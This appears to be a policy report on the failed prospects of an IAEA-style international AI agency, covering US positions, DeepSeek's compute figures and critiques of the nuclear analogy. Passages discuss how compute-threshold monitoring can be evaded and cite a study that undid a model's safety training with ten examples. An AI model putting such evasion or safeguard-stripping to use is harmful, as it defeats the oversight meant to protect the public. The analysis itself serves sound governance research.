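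The advisory body later reported little enthusiasm among states for a new organisation, without naming any of them. The American paper shows that one very important state, the US, did not want any new UN institutions. But the paper can't have caused the members' decision. According to Lynch, they had already conceded at the March briefing that it would be premature to pursue a body modelled on the IAEA. The Americans objected later, to a much weaker package.

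In July 2024, the United States was among the states that reopened the draft Global Digital Compact. In CEPA's *UN Attempts AI Power Grab*, Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, attributed this partly to the draft's AI proposals. She wrote that the United States and its allies worried that UN involvement could open the door to China and to autocratic control of AI. Her article is hostile to the UN and may exaggerate the importance of this worry, but the worry was evidently current in Washington a year before Trump's officials made it policy.

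The Biden administration showed signs of greater ambition late in its term. A national security memorandum of October 2024 required the State Department to write a strategy for international AI governance, covering competitors as well as allies (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The strategy could in principle have included verification, but the administration had only three months left. On 19 December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Security Council that its members should help to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

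Among these officials, Blinken came closest to the upper steps of the scale, but he was referring to an existing body in which the United States has a veto. According to the United Nations record, he listed his government's achievements: company commitments, General Assembly resolutions, the institute network, and its signature of a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which is binding but creates no inspectorate. It was Ecuador's foreign minister who raised the possibility of a new international regulatory body that day, and she had in mind the physical products that AI depends on.

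### From the AI order to the Action Plan

Trump's first AI order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", dealt with domestic policy and had nothing to do with international institutions. He signed it on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office.

Trump's next order, on 4 February, was much broader and did not single out AI. It required the Secretary of State to review the international organisations, conventions and treaties the United States belonged to and identify those contrary to its interests, according to IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies*. Vance spoke in Paris a week later. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* observes that even then, American officials had declined to sign a declaration but had not explicitly rejected global governance.

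The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes a policy for achieving and keeping American supremacy over China through innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under a heading on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, officials wrote that the United States supported cooperation among like-minded nations, but that too many such efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". They also complained that Chinese companies had influenced some of these efforts in order to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

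Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reads this as opposition to any AI framework from an international body. But in the passage, the officials objected more narrowly to what such bodies had produced and who had influenced them. A government with those complaints could stay and argue for something better. The heading also suggests staying, since it is hard to counter Chinese influence in a body one has left. On this reading, the Action Plan left room for American participation in international AI governance, at least on American terms.

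### Kratsios at the Security Council

Two months later, on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took a harder line. He told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports.

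*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine-made United Nations transcript, contains his reasons. He thought a flourishing future depended on free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations, not on "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation, along with social equity and "climate catastrophism".

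The last of these reasons most weakens the case for an agency. OpenAI's founders had proposed one specifically to deal with existential risk, so a government that thinks the risk is imaginary sees no need for its inspectors. Kratsios accepted that the improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen political control, but he wanted to address this through American law and American standards for military AI.

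His argument from sovereignty is less persuasive. A state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to admit IAEA inspectors, and nobody had proposed an AI agency that would act without states' consent. The UN was not proposing centralised control that week either, since the Global Dialogue, which Guterres launched the next day, cannot issue rules. His fear that regulation leads to tyranny deserves a more careful answer, because an authority that could block the release of any powerful model would itself hold great power, which governments might misuse.

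Kratsios also asked other governments to adopt American AI. An export scheme would offer them "full-stack" packages of the hardware, models and software needed to run AI services, so that each country could build what he called its own "sovereign" AI ecosystem with secure American technology. The strategy, according to the CSIS analysis, is that if enough countries use American systems, American standards become the world's standards in practice without anyone having to negotiate them. The aim of spreading American technology was not entirely new. In August 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, told The Washington Times (2024) that the Biden administration also wanted AI to spread globally without reaching troublemakers.

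Few others in the debate shared Kratsios's view. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted the UN to play a central role. Panama's foreign minister called for an international regulatory framework and independent audits of AI systems. Bengio, who briefed the Council, asked governments to invest in the technology for verifying agreements. Russia doubted that AI in general was a proper subject for the Security Council, but that is a much smaller objection than rejecting international governance altogether.

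### Using AI to verify a weapons ban

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would pioneer an AI system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the UN could play a "constructive" role, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate to check that states obey it.

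Trump and Kratsios did not strictly contradict each other. Trump proposed using AI to help inspectors look for weapons, whereas an international AI agency would inspect AI itself. American diplomats made the same distinction in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a General Assembly committee on 27 October. They called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" but predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

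Still, the proposal shows that Trump was prepared to accept international verification, and to involve the UN, for a danger he took seriously. This suggests that the administration's low estimate of the risks from AI and its wish to stay ahead of China mattered more than any general objection to international verification. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that people had misread Washington's scepticism and that there was room for American leadership at the UN. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the administration's behaviour over the next five months did not support his view.

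### The withdrawals of January 2026

In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of international organisations, which led the US to withdraw from many of them the following January. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) puts the total at 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The memorandum of 7 January, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), requires departments to stop participating in these bodies and funding them.

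None of the 66 exists mainly to govern AI, but a few have some connection with it. These include the IPCC, one of the three models Guterres had named in July 2023; the UN System Chief Executives Board, which had told the advisory body how existing agencies could deal with AI; and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet and has done some work on AI. The institute network is not among the 66, and the United States remained a member of it.

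The withdrawals are therefore poor evidence about AI policy in particular, though a government that was leaving the IPCC was unlikely to welcome a similar panel for AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN Scientific Panel. In the debate, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A week later, Kratsios repeated his "totally reject" line at the New Delhi summit (Daily Tribune, *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

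### Why American consent matters so much

An inspectorate for frontier AI would have little to inspect without the United States. The administration's page on *America's AI Action Plan* calls the country the global leader in data centre construction, computing hardware performance and models. The UN Scientific Panel's figures on computing power support at least part of this claim. American companies also design most leading AI chips, although factories in Taiwan make the bulk of them.

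This dominance also gives the United States the means to bring other countries in. The IAEA helps countries with nuclear technology in exchange for their accepting safeguards. In a similar bargain over AI, the most attractive offers would probably be advanced chips and access to the best models, most of which come from American companies. Under Kratsios's export programme, countries can obtain such technology from the United States without admitting international inspectors. If the programme succeeds, an agency would have less to offer them.

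American consent would also matter after an inspection. The IAEA refers serious breaches to the Security Council, where the United States could veto any action against itself. Wasil gives two examples of international inspectorates' dependence on the great powers. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stricter measures. The 2015 agreement that opened Iran to extensive IAEA inspections lost much of its force after the first Trump administration withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

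The United States also pays 22% of the UN's dues, according to Brimmer in *Trump’s UN Speech Puts the Benefits of Global Cooperation at Risk*. This is probably its least important advantage here, because an agency need not depend on the UN's budget. Other rich countries could pay for an inspectorate, but they could not give it access to data centres in the United States.

Other governments can build institutions despite American opposition. They founded the International Criminal Court without the United States and appointed the UN Scientific Panel over its objection. A group of states could have drafted a treaty for an AI agency in the hope that a later American president would join. None did, before January 2025 or in the year that followed. They may have thought an agency would be pointless without the United States, or they may not have wanted one themselves.

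### A live prospect or an old reluctance?

One view is that Trump's officials stopped something their predecessors were building. The CSIS analysis calls Kratsios's speech a "sharper break" with earlier policy and notes that even the first Trump administration endorsed international AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Another view is that the second Trump administration only said publicly what American diplomats had already written privately. Comparing the two administrations on the scale of institutional strength shows that each view is right about different steps.

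| Step | Biden administration | Second Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Called a UN panel premature, then praised the Compact that provided for one | Allowed the UN to found the panel without a vote, then voted against its members |
| Discussing policy | Led a UN resolution; signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations | Refused the Paris statement; endorsed the New Delhi declaration |
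| Testing jointly | Launched the institute network | Stayed in the network |
| Setting standards | Promoted non-binding norms; signed a human rights treaty | Promotes American standards through exports |
| Verifying | Proposed nothing for AI | Rejects UN control of AI; offers AI to help verify a weapons ban |
| Enforcing | Hoped the Security Council would "eventually" enforce norms | Rejects it |

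An international body would need verification powers to be an agency, and there was already no realistic prospect of those when Trump returned to office. The Biden administration had declined to support an agency in 2023 and had opposed much weaker institutions in April 2024. The two administrations shared some of their reasons. Biden's diplomats wrote that decisions on AI "should not necessarily be centralized in the U.N. system", and under Trump, Kratsios objected to centralised control. Both administrations also worried about Chinese influence. The advisory body had itself put the agency aside by March 2024, ten months before Trump's return.

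The change of administration did matter on the lower steps, and it may have affected the long-term chances of an agency. Biden's diplomats called new institutions premature because nobody had shown where existing ones fell short. Evidence of gaps could have overcome that objection in time, and it did soften. Eight months after the confidential paper, Blinken was praising the Compact. Kratsios objected on grounds of sovereignty, which a scientific report on the dangers of AI would not by itself address. Supporters of an agency had hoped that shared evidence would gradually persuade governments, but under Trump the US, the most important of them, disputed that the UN should be collecting it.

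It is much harder to say what a second Democratic administration would have done. The State Department might have written an ambitious strategy under the October 2024 memorandum, but given the Biden administration's record, it would more likely have recommended further voluntary norms.

The Trump administration did not rule out all cooperation, though the kinds it was considering would not require an inspectorate. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he also said, according to Nextgov, that officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes.

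## Did DeepSeek and the race with China rule out an agency?

The Biden and Trump administrations both worried about Chinese influence over AI rules. In January 2025 they also had to consider that China might catch up, after DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best, apparently at a small fraction of the cost.

DeepSeek could have damaged the prospects of an international agency in two ways. A government with a rival close behind may see any limit on its own companies as surrender. And inspectors who look for AI projects by counting chips and computation will miss projects that need little of either. DeepSeek came too late to explain why governments had not already proposed an agency, but it exposed a weakness in relying on chip and computation counts to run one.

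### Two models and a misleading price

DeepSeek published the first of the two models, V3, in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a language model with 671 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The model uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves a lot of computation. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, a variant of Nvidia's H100 that American export rules allowed into China until 2023. The company put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour.

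DeepSeek released the second model, R1, with open weights on 20 January 2025. To make it, DeepSeek trained V3 further in reasoning, mainly on mathematics and coding, by rewarding correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that a first version reasoned well but mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so the researchers added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and trained again. The research group Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's o1 beat R1 on only six of the eleven benchmarks where DeepSeek reported results for both. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

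News reports often gave $6 million as the cost of R1, but that covered only the final training run of V3. The extra training for R1 cost $294,000, a figure DeepSeek first disclosed that September, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Neither sum includes salaries, earlier experiments or chip purchases. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) compared the $6 million to a single item on a bill of materials, and estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware and had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

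Even so, DeepSeek did save money on training. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable American model, at tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI found DeepSeek's figures plausible and attributed the low cost to better algorithms that DeepSeek had developed over the previous year. It judged DeepSeek to be about six months behind the leading American companies.

### What politicians and companies said

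Investors reacted to R1 a week after its release. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping roughly $600 billion off its value, and the Nasdaq index lost more than 3% (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

Trump told American industries that DeepSeek was a wake-up call and that they should be "laser-focused on competing to win". But he also called cheaper AI "a positive", since American companies might copy the method and save billions (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*). Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases.

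According to Meyer (2025), *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right to rescind Biden's rules on AI safety, because they had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. But Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its AI companies. Trump also rescinded Biden's order on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the markets fell, so Sacks was using DeepSeek to defend a decision Trump had already made.

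Others wanted more government action. The law firm Mintz (2025) described calls from lawmakers and companies for tighter chip export controls and clearer federal AI standards, and thought the episode called Trump's hands-off approach into question. None of these reactions concerned an international agency. The politicians were arguing about American law and exports, and no government had proposed an agency for them to oppose.

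### The race was older than DeepSeek

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states, above all the United States and China, that one side must win. Chatham House, the London policy institute, explains that this makes restraint unattractive. If the winner gets a superintelligence that gives it an advantage no rival can match, losing is itself an existential risk, and a government that slows down to reduce the dangers of AI becomes more likely to lose. Chatham House concludes that competition between the two powers has brought discussions of global AI governance "to a standstill".

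Leicht lists several drawbacks of inspection in such a race. Outsiders would need access to secret model weights and training processes, or to institutions that handle them. Companies would have to wait longer before releasing a model, and might have to disclose how much computation they had used. A government with a ten-year lead could tolerate a leak or a few months' delay, but either could be enough to erase a lead of six months.

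American politicians have used this reasoning openly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The article uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this pattern, in which officials and companies invoke national security to argue against safety rules. Cruz was talking about domestic law, but a senator who rejects domestic regulation on these grounds would be unlikely to accept inspections by an international agency.

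The political mechanism is plausible, and there is good evidence that people act on it, but it is much harder to show that it began with DeepSeek. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China to hold back Chinese AI and other technologies. The Information's *Why America's AI Dream Is Failing to Launch* says China seemed to be reeling from these controls that year. OpenAI's founders proposed their agency seven months after the restrictions were imposed.

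Talk of a race was also common in 2024. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that the United States had to reach superintelligence before China. By August the magazine Palladium had published a rebuttal of such views, *The AI arms race isn't inevitable* (cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In November, two months before R1 appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its recommendations to Congress. The first was a programme to race to artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

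DeepSeek probably made race framing more persuasive. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about their technology, argues that competition with China had already created a sense of urgency and that R1 intensified it. This is a judgement about the general climate rather than a measurement. Counting race language in speeches and hearings before and after January 2025 would give better evidence of the change, but the count would have to separate DeepSeek's influence from that of a new president who took office the day R1 was released.

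If rivalry with China was already intense in 2022, when the export controls began, it can't be what changed between 2023 and 2025. Both governments also signed the Bletchley declaration a year later. But a declaration is easy to sign, and rivalry may well have been one reason no government with leading AI companies offered to admit inspectors even in 2023, when the idea of an agency was most popular.

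### How much computation DeepSeek used

The technical argument depends on measuring computation. Governments cannot easily tell what a model will be able to do before a company has trained it, so regulators use the amount of computation as a rough substitute. OpenAI's founders had suggested tracking it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) set out a fuller design. Companies would notify their government before any training run above a compute threshold, and an international agency would monitor how governments enforced this. Only countries that complied could import the best chips. Auditors could send coded challenges to chips at random, and a chip that failed to reply in time might be running an undeclared training run.

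To estimate the computation, one multiplies three numbers. For every token, each active parameter needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, or six in all. For V3 this gives:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

| Training run or threshold | Operations | Compared with V3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
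| Threshold in EU law | 10²⁵ | 3 times |
| GPT-4 (2023), as estimated by Belfield | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 times |
| Threshold in Biden's revoked order | 10²⁶ | 30 times |
| Largest run Belfield thought possible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 60,000 times |

Training V3 took about a third of the computation at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the amount at which Biden's order required companies to report to the US government. Epoch AI estimated that the first stage of R1's reasoning training took 6.1 × 10²³ operations. Doubling that to allow for a second stage, and adding V3's training, gives a total of about 4.5 × 10²⁴, still less than half the EU threshold. A treaty that used either threshold as its only test would have allowed DeepSeek to train R1 without reporting it.

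Most of the reduction in computation comes from using only some of V3's parameters for each token. If V3 had used all 671 billion, the same calculation would give about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU threshold. This design put the model well below the threshold without reducing its overall size.

Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in about twenty months. An agency could keep lowering its threshold to follow a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, but it would then have to inspect more and more developers. If it raised the threshold to follow the most advanced models, as Belfield expected regulators to do, it would no longer cover older dangers once they needed less computation.

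Belfield had seen the problem coming. Three months before V3 appeared, he wrote that significant algorithmic improvements would make his proposals "much less motivating".

Open weights create a further difficulty, because people can alter a model after its release with too little computation for any compute threshold to detect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks R1 strengthens the case for an institution like the IAEA. He argues that export controls failed to stop a capable Chinese model and that restricting access pushes people towards unsupervised channels. He would rather have an international body oversee checks built into chips. This would help with the weakness DeepSeek exposed,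 but Gomes accepts that older chips without such features are a problem, and there are already many of them.

### Why the largest projects are still hard to hide

OpenAI's founders proposed an agency for only the most powerful systems. Such an agency could still work if it missed a model like V3, as long as the most dangerous systems needed far more computing power, which so far they do. Patel and colleagues expected developers to spend any savings on larger models, and Meyer reported that DeepSeek admitted access to chips was its biggest bottleneck.

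The gap in computing capacity between China and the United States was still large in late 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have provided less than 3% of the Chinese site's capacity and about 0.2% of the American site's.

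Chinese companies had kept fairly close to American ones in models but remained far behind in hardware. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the figure at roughly seven times and American models six to nine months ahead. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

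Large sites are also visible from the air. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the clearing of land at the Inner Mongolian site to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, when a satellite image showed the cooling fans turning. Analysts estimated the power supply from the number and size of the cooling units, and then estimated the number of chips. They did this without the kind of permission an inspector would need to enter a nuclear plant.

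But their estimate has a wide margin, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs more information to know how China uses its computing power, and recommends something like the identity checks that banks run on customers. If Colossus 2 could devote all its chips to one job as efficiently as DeepSeek did, it could repeat V3's training run in under three hours. Finding a run like that would require usage records or staff inside the building.

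Small secret clusters would be harder still to find. Gomes mentions a network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025 after it had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Even at $40,000 each, that would be 4,000 chips, almost twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy would have expected a model like V3 to need at least 16,000 chips, and inspectors looking for a cluster of that size would have missed the training run. But a developer usually has more chips than it uses for any one run, and inspectors who kept a register of chip owners would probably have noticed a company with access to 50,000.

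DeepSeek therefore weakened the case for a simple threshold without ruling out verification. An agency could still watch the few companies able to build the largest systems, which was most of what the founders had asked for. But it could not guarantee that nobody else would match those systems' abilities a year or two later, and any treaty would have to specify what happens then.

### Could rivalry have led to an agreement?

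Rivals have signed some of the most important arms agreements. The IAEA dates from the Cold War, and both superpowers joined. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. Neither could expect to win by building more, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. By this reasoning, DeepSeek should have improved the prospects for an agency, because an American government that could no longer count on winning had more to gain from limits on both sides.

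Leicht's own example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States and other naval powers agreed to limit their battleships only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need for more ships. Reasonable arguments had achieved nothing before then. In January 2025 the AI race wasn't yet too expensive for either side. Trump had just announced the Stargate data centres, and DeepSeek seemed to show that competing might cost much less than people had thought, which if anything made an agreement less urgent.

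The two countries were also less evenly matched than the Cold War superpowers had been. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other no matter what the other did, so a small lead mattered little. Many people in AI believe that a small lead in superintelligence could be decisive, which would justify doing almost anything to keep it. They may be wrong, but a government that shares this belief has a reason to refuse limits even when its rival is close behind.

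Parrack draws a more hopeful conclusion from the American lead in computing power. More computing power allows more AI systems to do research and more experiments to run at once, so he argues that the United States could slow down at the frontier and lose little or no speed overall. He considers several objections, including that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate, and that export controls might fail. If he is right, restraint would not have meant defeat, even after R1. But his argument supports an international agency less well than a slowdown controlled by the United States, since a country with a ninefold advantage has less need of the other side's promises.

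The nuclear precedent also suggests that inspection comes late. The 1972 treaty relied on each side's own satellites and other means of monitoring. The superpowers did not agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987, after long negotiations and several crises. Counting data centres from space is roughly equivalent to the monitoring of 1972, but as of late 2026 Washington and Beijing had no treaty to verify.

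## Was the case for an agency weak from the start?

An international AI agency might have failed even without Trump's election, DeepSeek's success or a French summit. The IAEA may have been a poor comparison, or no important government may have stood to gain from an agency. Critics were disputing the IAEA comparison within three weeks of OpenAI's May 2023 statement.

Belfield, who supports an agency and wrote a design for one in September 2024, concedes that nobody had made a substantive proposal in mid-2023. Supporters had offered a comparison instead, and critics attacked that because they had little else to examine.

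### Is software too unlike uranium?

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI because it differs physically from nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon requires special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of these. AI is software with very many uses, and some developers publish theirs openly.

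Defenders of the comparison reply that making a model requires physical resources, even if the finished model may be intangible. In *Going Nuclear?* (2023), Backovsky and Bryson pointed out that all computation takes space and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resembled controls on nuclear equipment. Belfield adds that an agency for frontier AI could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. By his count, each type of equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

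This reply works until a developer releases a model's weights. After that, copies can spread without passing through any building an inspector could visit. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that even researchers who favour controlling hardware accept that nuclear technology has no direct equivalent, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But OpenAI's founders mainly wanted to supervise the largest projects before release. The reply is strongest there, apart from the problem with compute thresholds that DeepSeek exposed.

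*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, added two arguments. The first was that Chinese companies would eventually end the concentration of chipmaking, and that the smuggling of Nvidia chips was a sign that governments were already struggling to control the supply. The second was that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas a slightly weaker AI model is only slightly less useful.

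The second argument is more relevant to an inspectorate. Nuclear inspectors know roughly what they are trying to prevent, but AI inspectors would have to enforce a threshold that somebody had chosen on a continuous scale. The contributors allow that superintelligence could sharply divide those who have it from those who don't, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's founders more or less assumed it would arrive. Much of this disagreement is therefore about what AI will become, and a better-designed agency would not settle it.

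### Did governments have to agree on the danger first?

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued from nuclear history that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and on what it is. He wrote that, as of June 2023, nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world.

Afina and Lewis likewise saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk, and worried that talk of one was distracting people from the harm AI was already doing, particularly to ethnic minorities and in developing countries. They still suggested a new agency, inspired by the IPCC and similar to the scientific panel that the UN created two years later.

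Belfield answers that the main governments were in remarkable agreement that frontier AI could threaten national security. He accepts that scientists had no consensus about future systems, but expects the national institutes to supply the missing evidence by testing new models. The Bletchley declaration supports his claim about governments, although signing a declaration is much easier than admitting inspectors. His expectation of the institutes looks weaker in hindsight, because their published joint tests dealt mostly with matters such as fraud, privacy and cybersecurity, and could not have shown whether AI was likely to cause a catastrophe.

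Agreement on the danger may not have been enough anyway, because governments can still refuse an agency if they think it will help a rival more than themselves. Governments knew after August 1945 what an atomic bomb could do. The following year the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. One of the studies Hatz reviews attributes the rejection to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. The IAEA did not open until 1957, and its powers were far weaker than those in the plan.

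### How well would the inspectors have to perform?

A third criticism concerned the IAEA itself. In June 2023, Watson of the Hudson Institute argued that if the people alarmed about AI were right and relied on an IAEA-style solution, "we’re already doomed".

Few others judged the IAEA so harshly. Afina and Lewis did not want to copy it, but they called its safeguards extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Backovsky and Bryson admired its independence. In 2003 its director general contradicted the American position by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Belfield stressed that the agency took on its role gradually, starting with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

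Wasil gives more mixed evidence. Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, and the inspectors arrived afterwards. In 2024 American officials concluded that Russia was using chemical weapons in its war in Ukraine, but the organisation that polices the ban on them opened no official investigation.

How much these failures matter depends on how dangerous AI is. The world has so far survived a nuclear-armed North Korea, so an inspectorate that catches most offenders can count as a success. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity, the same record would be far from good enough, though inspectors who might miss something could still be safer than none. Wasil also thinks an agreement need not be permanent, since its purpose would be to give researchers time to learn how to control advanced AI, whether that took ten years or fifty.

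By 2025, Hatz was able to review 43 works that used the nuclear comparison to draw lessons for AI. Many discussed the IAEA as a model, but most analyses also stressed its limits, and several argued against replicating any single institution. This is fairly strong evidence against copying the IAEA directly, because the sample probably leans towards people who find nuclear history useful. Hatz left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case in enough depth or making recommendations.

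Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The comparison could be useful in these ways even if an IAEA for AI would not work.

### Who would have gained from an agreement?

Even a workable agency would have needed governments that wanted one. Leicht, writing in 2025 after the Paris summit, argues that no important government did. In his view, advocates treat AI governance as a coordination problem and keep searching for a design that would satisfy everybody. He thinks no such design exists for an agreement made before a crisis, because of what each group of countries wants:

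- The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help and has no regulatory standard that it wants others to adopt. What it wants from allies mostly lies elsewhere, in manufacturing, military bases or help with export controls.
- China could not succeed with a proposal of its own, because countries that followed it would risk losing access to American chips and models.
- Middle powers, such as Britain and France, have little leverage over the two leaders and often know less about AI. The leaders would also suspect them of using an agreement to catch up.

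The description of the middle powers needs some qualification. According to Belfield, the French commission that Anne Bouverot co-chaired recommended a World AI Organization to define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Such a body would have been strong, at the fourth step of the scale or higher. But the organisers of the Paris summit, whose preparations Bouverot led, later ruled out a single governance initiative. France had advisers who wanted such an organisation but no obvious way to bring the United States into it, the weakness Leicht describes.

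Leicht's second argument is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. He cites an American framework that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips and gave only the first unlimited access. India was in the second tier, and EU members were split between tiers. Leicht thinks governments that grasped the importance of AI would have fought over their places with threats, counter-offers and meetings of leaders, but he saw nothing of the kind. It is hard to imagine governments being so relaxed about their supply of oil, though the evidence is indirect because some may have protested privately.

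Leicht also argues that diplomacy is too slow. Foreign Policy's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* had made the same objection in 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's statement, calling it "likely a pipe dream" to build such an institution fast enough to match AI's progress. Leicht adds that governments' priorities would keep changing during the talks. Negotiators might begin with deepfakes and copyright and find three years later that their leaders cared about military advantage. Those leaders would have little reason to honour compromises that junior officials had made for other purposes.

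### Leicht's historical cases

Leicht expects agreements to be narrow and to come after a shock or a change in incentives. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, described in the previous section, fits this expectation well.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 fits his distinction less well. He counts it as reactive because the danger of nuclear weapons was already familiar, but accepts that it was also preventive. By that standard, a treaty signed once dangerous AI systems were familiar, but before any disaster, would be reactive too, so his distinction rules out much less than it first appears to. The deal also relied on the IAEA, by then 58 years old. Diplomats could promise extensive inspections because earlier governments had built an inspectorate without knowing that they would need it for Iran. This is an argument for founding an agency early, even a weak one.

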